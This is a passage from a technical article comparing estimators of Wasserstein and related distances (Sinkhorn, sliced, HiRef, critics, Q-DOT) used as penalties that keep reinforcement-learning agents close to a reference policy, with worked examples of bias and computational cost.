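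1. Replace each ground cost c with the weight exp(−c/ρ), so that expensive moves start with small weights.
2. Multiply each row by the number that makes it add up to the agent's share of time in that state.
3. Multiply each column by the number that makes it add up to the reference's share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns are all correct.

The fourth step is necessary because correcting the columns spoils the rows, though by less each time.

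Suppose an agent spends 80% of its time in room 1 and 20% in room 2, while the reference spends half its time in each. If the ground cost between the rooms is 1 and ρ is 0.5, moves between rooms start with a weight of e⁻² ≈ 0.135.

| Stage | Stays in 1 | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 1 | Stays in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 1 |
| First iteration, rows | 0.705 | 0.095 | 0.024 | 0.176 |
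| First iteration, columns | 0.484 | 0.176 | 0.016 | 0.324 |
| Second iteration, rows | 0.587 | 0.213 | 0.010 | 0.190 |
| Second iteration, columns | 0.492 | 0.264 | 0.008 | 0.236 |
| After many iterations | 0.494 | 0.306 | 0.006 | 0.194 |
| Exact plan | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

After two iterations the columns are correct, but the entries for room 1 add up to 0.756 instead of 0.8. The transport cost at that point is 0.272. It eventually settles at 0.312, slightly above the exact value of 0.3, because smoothing moves a little mass in the wrong direction. In this example, stopping early makes the agent look closer to the reference than it is.

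The algorithm also provides the training signal with negligible extra computation. Dividing a row's total multiplier by the agent's share of time in that state, taking the logarithm and multiplying by ρ gives the test function u, which is the penalty per step.

Each iteration reads all N² entries of the table twice, once for the rows and once for the columns. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes that this work suits graphics processors. In the title of *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017), "near-linear" refers to the size of the table, so the running time still grows at least as fast as N². For an error of τ, *Computational Optimal Transport* gives a total number of operations proportional to N² log N/τ³. Zhu and colleagues cite a later bound with τ² in place of τ³, so halving the error takes four times the work instead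 of eight.

### How much to smooth

Smoothing changes the penalty as well as the speed. The next table continues the example with λ = 1. The "extra penalty" is how much more a step in room 1 costs the agent than a step in room 2. The debiased columns use the Sinkhorn divergence,

S(μ, ν) = W_ρ(μ, ν) − ½ W_ρ(μ, μ) − ½ W_ρ(ν, ν),

which is zero when the two distributions agree.

| Smoothing ρ | Transport cost of the plan | Extra penalty | Debiased divergence | Extra penalty, debiased |
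|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

At ρ = 0.5 the transport cost is off by only 4%, but the extra penalty has fallen by almost half. A designer who checked only the reported distance would miss that drop. With very heavy smoothing, the plan pairs states at random and both rooms are equally far from the reference on average, so the penalty no longer discourages the agent from spending all its time in room 1.

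Debiasing restores most of the training signal but lowers the computed value. If each step in room 1 does 1 unit of harm and room 2 is harmless, the agent causes 0.3 more harm per step than the reference, exactly the maximum the W₁ guarantee allows. That guarantee doesn't apply to the debiased divergence, so a value of 0.09 doesn't limit the extra harm, which here is more than three times as large.

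Very light smoothing can instead make the algorithm divide by zero. In the corridor, this happens when the agent is furthest from the reference. With the reference in cell 0 and the agent in cell 10, ρ = 0.05 gives the only useful route a weight of e⁻²⁰⁰, which a 32-bit number stores as zero. Working with logarithms of the weights avoids this, though convergence is still slower. Zhu and colleagues suggest a ρ on the same scale as typical ground costs, but the table shows that half the ground cost can already be too much.

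### Sorting instead of matching

On a line, matching mass from left to right gives the exact Wasserstein distance, so sorting the states is enough. The sliced Wasserstein distance uses this in higher dimensions by projecting the states onto many random directions, computing the distance along each, and averaging the results. With L directions, d dimensions and N states, the work is proportional to LdN + LN log N. For 10,000 states of 20 numbers each and 100 directions, that is roughly 33 million operations, a third of the number of entries in the full table.

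Projection never moves points farther apart, so the sliced distance never exceeds the unsliced one. Two points ten metres apart have a sliced distance of about 6.4 metres in two dimensions and 0.8 metres in a hundred. Adding sensors to a robot adds dimensions, which weakens the penalty unless the designer also raises λ. Slicing in this form also assumes Euclidean distance, so it can't add 100 for moves into the cliff cell.

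He, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Wasserstein Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, used a variant that matches states by their order along a random direction, then adds up the original distances between matched states. This can overestimate the Wasserstein distance, which uses the matching with the smallest total. They wanted a set of policies that visit different places, and a separate critic for every pair would have required 45 networks for ten policies. Their method gives one number per episode, and training improved when they divided it among the steps.

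Any valid transport plan gives an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between two batches, and any function within the slope limit gives a lower bound. A designer who computes both knows how far off her estimate could be. If the bounds are far apart, a safety penalty that keeps an agent near its reference should use the upper one.

### A million points

*Hierarchical Refinement* (Halmos, Gold and colleagues, 2025) matches every point without building the full table. The simplest form of its algorithm, HiRef, splits both samples in half so that each point and its best partner land in corresponding halves. It then keeps splitting the halves in the same way until only single pairs remain, which takes twenty rounds for a million points. Memory grows in proportion to N, and time in proportion to N log N.

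In tests on synthetic data, an exact solver ran on up to 512 points and Sinkhorn on up to 16,384. HiRef ran on 1,048,576 points, for which a full table with an entry for every pair would take 4.4 terabytes. On measurements of cells from mouse embryos, HiRef's matching had a transport cost of 21.81 and Sinkhorn's had 21.91 (lower is better), so HiRef's speed did not make it less accurate there.

HiRef is guaranteed to find the best matching only if every split is optimal, which the solvers that make the splits can't ensure. It also needs samples of equal size, so it suits two batches of visited states better than an expert's map with unequal weights. The time per point is still large. Halmos and colleagues did not test it in reinforcement learning, where the agent's half of the data changes with every update.

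### How many samples a distance needs

A perfect solver finds the distance between two samples, which can differ from the distance between the policies that produced them. In d dimensions, where d is at least three, the error of an estimate from N samples can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/d), because halving the typical gap between neighbouring samples takes 2ᵈ times as many samples. That is eight times as many in three dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten. If the humanoid's states filled all 376 dimensions, halving the error could take about 10¹¹³ times as much data. Real robots use only a small part of that space, but the problem is serious enough that Zhu and colleagues advise against comparing raw observations. Slicing largely avoids the problem, because each slice has only one dimension.

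Small batches bias the estimated distance, and averaging over many pairs of batches does not remove the bias. Suppose the agent and the reference both spend half their time in each of two rooms, so the true distance is zero. Two batches of ten states will rarely split between the rooms in the same proportions, and the average distance between them is 0.18. Averaging over a thousand such pairs would give about 0.18 instead of zero. With batches of 100, the average distance falls to 0.056.

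The bias can also change which policy scores best. In the earlier example of trusted runs that pass a pillar on either side, an agent that always hits the pillar has a distance of 1 at every batch size. An agent that copies the trusted mixture exactly has a true distance of 0, but its average distance is 2 in batches of one run, 1.09 in batches of four and 0.98 in batches of five. Training therefore favours the agent that crashes when batches have four runs or fewer.

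### Ratios where the reference has little data

Density ratios are also hard to estimate from samples, especially in the rare states that matter most for safety. Suppose the agent spends 1% of its time in a state that the reference visits once in 10,000 steps, so the true ratio is 100. A recording of 10,000 reference steps contains one visit on average, but 37% of such recordings contain none, which makes the estimated ratio infinite, and 26% contain two or more, which makes it 50 or less. To get within about 10% of the true ratio, the designer needs around a hundred visits, or about a million reference steps.

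A discriminator gives a finite ratio even for a state that never appears in the recording, but it bases that ratio on similar-looking states. If the states before and after the cliff edge look alike, the network may give both the same ratio.

### Training against the error

Errors in a distance estimate do more harm when an agent optimises against the estimate. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 familiar behaviours at a true distance of 1 from the reference and 100 unfamiliar ones at a true distance of 3, all earning the same reward. The estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar behaviours and 1 for the unfamiliar ones, where data is scarce. The lowest estimate will be about 0.68 among the familiar behaviours and about 0.49 among the unfamiliar ones. More often than not, training will therefore select an unfamiliar behaviour, which is three times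 as far from the reference as the familiar ones, even though each estimate is right on average.

An agent that learns by acting partly corrects such mistakes, because it visits the states that were wrongly estimated to be close, and the discriminator or critic then trains on those visits. By then the agent may already have caused harm. An offline agent never gets this correction. One safeguard would be to measure the final policy's distance with a second network that is trained on fresh data and was not used to train the policy.

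### Whether the choice of distance matters

Most direct comparisons come from offline learning, where the penalty keeps the policy near the recorded actions. An early one, *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019), introduced a framework called BRAC and used it to compare a KL computed with a copy of the base policy, a KL estimated by a discriminator, the Wasserstein distance estimated by a critic, and kernel maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD checks whether samples from two distributions resemble each other as much as they resemble samples from their own distribution. It needs no discriminator or critic, but in BRAC it did need samples from a trained copy of the base policy.

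On four simulated robots with five datasets each, no distance did consistently better or worse than the others. But Wu and colleagues had tried 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty weight for each variant and robot, and picked the best by running the policies. The two versions with a trained discriminator or critic were more sensitive to these settings. When they ran KL with the settings that were best for MMD, KL wrongly appeared worse. They could not tell which settings were good from the agents' own value estimates, so a designer who can't test policies would have to guess.

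Later results suggest that the estimator matters more than the distance. *BRAC+* (2021) replaced the sampled KL with a formula for an upper bound on it, which reduces random error, and added a term to stabilise the value estimates. It beat the earlier penalties by 40% to 87%. TD3+BC, an even simpler method, penalises the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one. According to *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this adds no significant computation. If the policy is deterministic, this is also an exact Wasserstein penalty, because only one transport plan exists.

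Omura, Mukuta and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps*, extend this idea to policies that vary their actions. Their method, Q-DOT, maps each recorded action to a better one. The map is the gradient of a convex function, and Yann Brenier proved that such a map produces its final distribution with the smallest possible average squared move. For a single steering angle, this means the map can shift the recorded angles but never reorder them. Swapping two angles would move both without changing the distribution, so the average squared move would overstate the squared distance. Because the map rules out such swaps, the average equals the squared Wasserstein distance, and the method needs no critic.

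The table gives average scores per task, on a scale where 100 matches a benchmark expert. Q-DOT and the critic version both learn their values by implicit Q-learning (IQL), which is also a method in its own right. (The first critic score uses the individual results, which add up to 484.4 instead of the published 480.1.)

| Tasks | Copying the data | IQL alone | Wasserstein penalty with a critic | Q-DOT |
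|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with walking robots | 52 | 77 | 54 | 79 |
| Six mazes | 17 | 63 | 41 | 64 |
| Three in a kitchen | 52 | 53 | 17 | 59 |

The critic version's failures are the most relevant result for safety because they suggest that raising the penalty weight λ can't make up for a poor estimate of the distance. Its policies sometimes strayed far from the recorded actions, and its scores stayed poor even with weights of up to 400. A strong enough penalty should make the agent copy the data, yet on the kitchen tasks it scored far below plain copying.

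The critic version uses W₁ and Q-DOT uses squared distances, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the estimator. Q-DOT's lead over IQL alone is also small outside the kitchen tasks. Q-DOT's exact distance applies to the moved actions, but the agent acts with a second policy, trained to copy those actions with extra weight on the best ones. The distance between that second policy and the data is not measured.

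Terpin, Lanzetti and colleagues, in *Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies*, also choose the moves directly instead of measuring a distance afterwards. Their algorithm moves each action to whichever alternative has the highest estimated benefit after subtracting a multiplier times the ground cost. To limit how far each update shifts the policy, it searches for the single multiplier that makes the average move equal the limit. They describe earlier Wasserstein methods for policy updates as slower than the standard KL-based ones.

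Computing a transport plan may be unnecessary in some cases. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) tested rewards for staying close to a recording of an expert. One used optimal transport, and another used only the distance to the nearest expert state. For two trajectories of 1,000 steps, transport needs a table of a million distances, while a search tree can find the nearest states without one. Offline, with a strong learning algorithm, the two rewards performed practically equally, with total scores over nine tasks of 752 for transport and 758 for the nearest state. Online, on nine robot-arm tasks, agents trained with transport succeeded 44% of the time, and those trained with the nearest-state reward never did. Agents trained with a reward that matched states by time step, with some smoothing, succeeded 49% of the time, and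 this reward didn't require solving a transport problem.

Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to an agent's ability to score well near any expert state, including the starting one, without making progress. That would matter less for a safety penalty, because a separate task reward gives the agent a reason to move on. The more serious weakness is that the nearest-state rule does not account for how often the reference visits a state. If the reference spends 1% of its time in a hazard, an agent could spend all its time there without penalty.

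These experiments measured task performance rather than harm, and most of them compared actions, not the states visited. The table below compares the methods for N sampled states, or a batch of N, where each state is described by d numbers and L is the number of directions.

| Distance | Estimator | Cost | Without overlap | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL between actions | Formula | One pass over the actions | Very large or infinite | Misses small differences that build up over many steps |
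| f-divergence of visits | Discriminator | Training a network alongside the policy | Infinite or flat in theory; depends on the network in practice | Wrong ratios where reference data are scarce |
| Kernel MMD | Average similarity of pairs | N² pairs | Nearly flat once samples are far apart | Unsuitable scale for similarity |
| W₁ | Critic | Several critic updates per policy update | Grows with distance | Wrong slope, so the wrong effective λ |
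| Exact Wasserstein | Network simplex | N³ log N time, N² memory | Grows with distance | Small batches, because large ones take too long |
| Smoothed Wasserstein | Sinkhorn | N² time per iteration, N² memory | Grows, but very light smoothing can cause division by zero | Heavy smoothing weakens the penalty |
| Sliced Wasserstein | Projection and sorting | LdN + LN log N time | Grows with distance | Understates the distance, more so in high dimensions |
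| Wasserstein between equal samples | HiRef | N log N time, N memory | Grows with distance | Poor splits overstate the distance |
| Squared Wasserstein between actions | Convex map (Q-DOT) | Training one extra network | Grows with distance | The policy that acts differs from the one measured |
| Nearest reference state | Search tree | About N log N time | Grows with distance | Ignores how often the reference visits a state |
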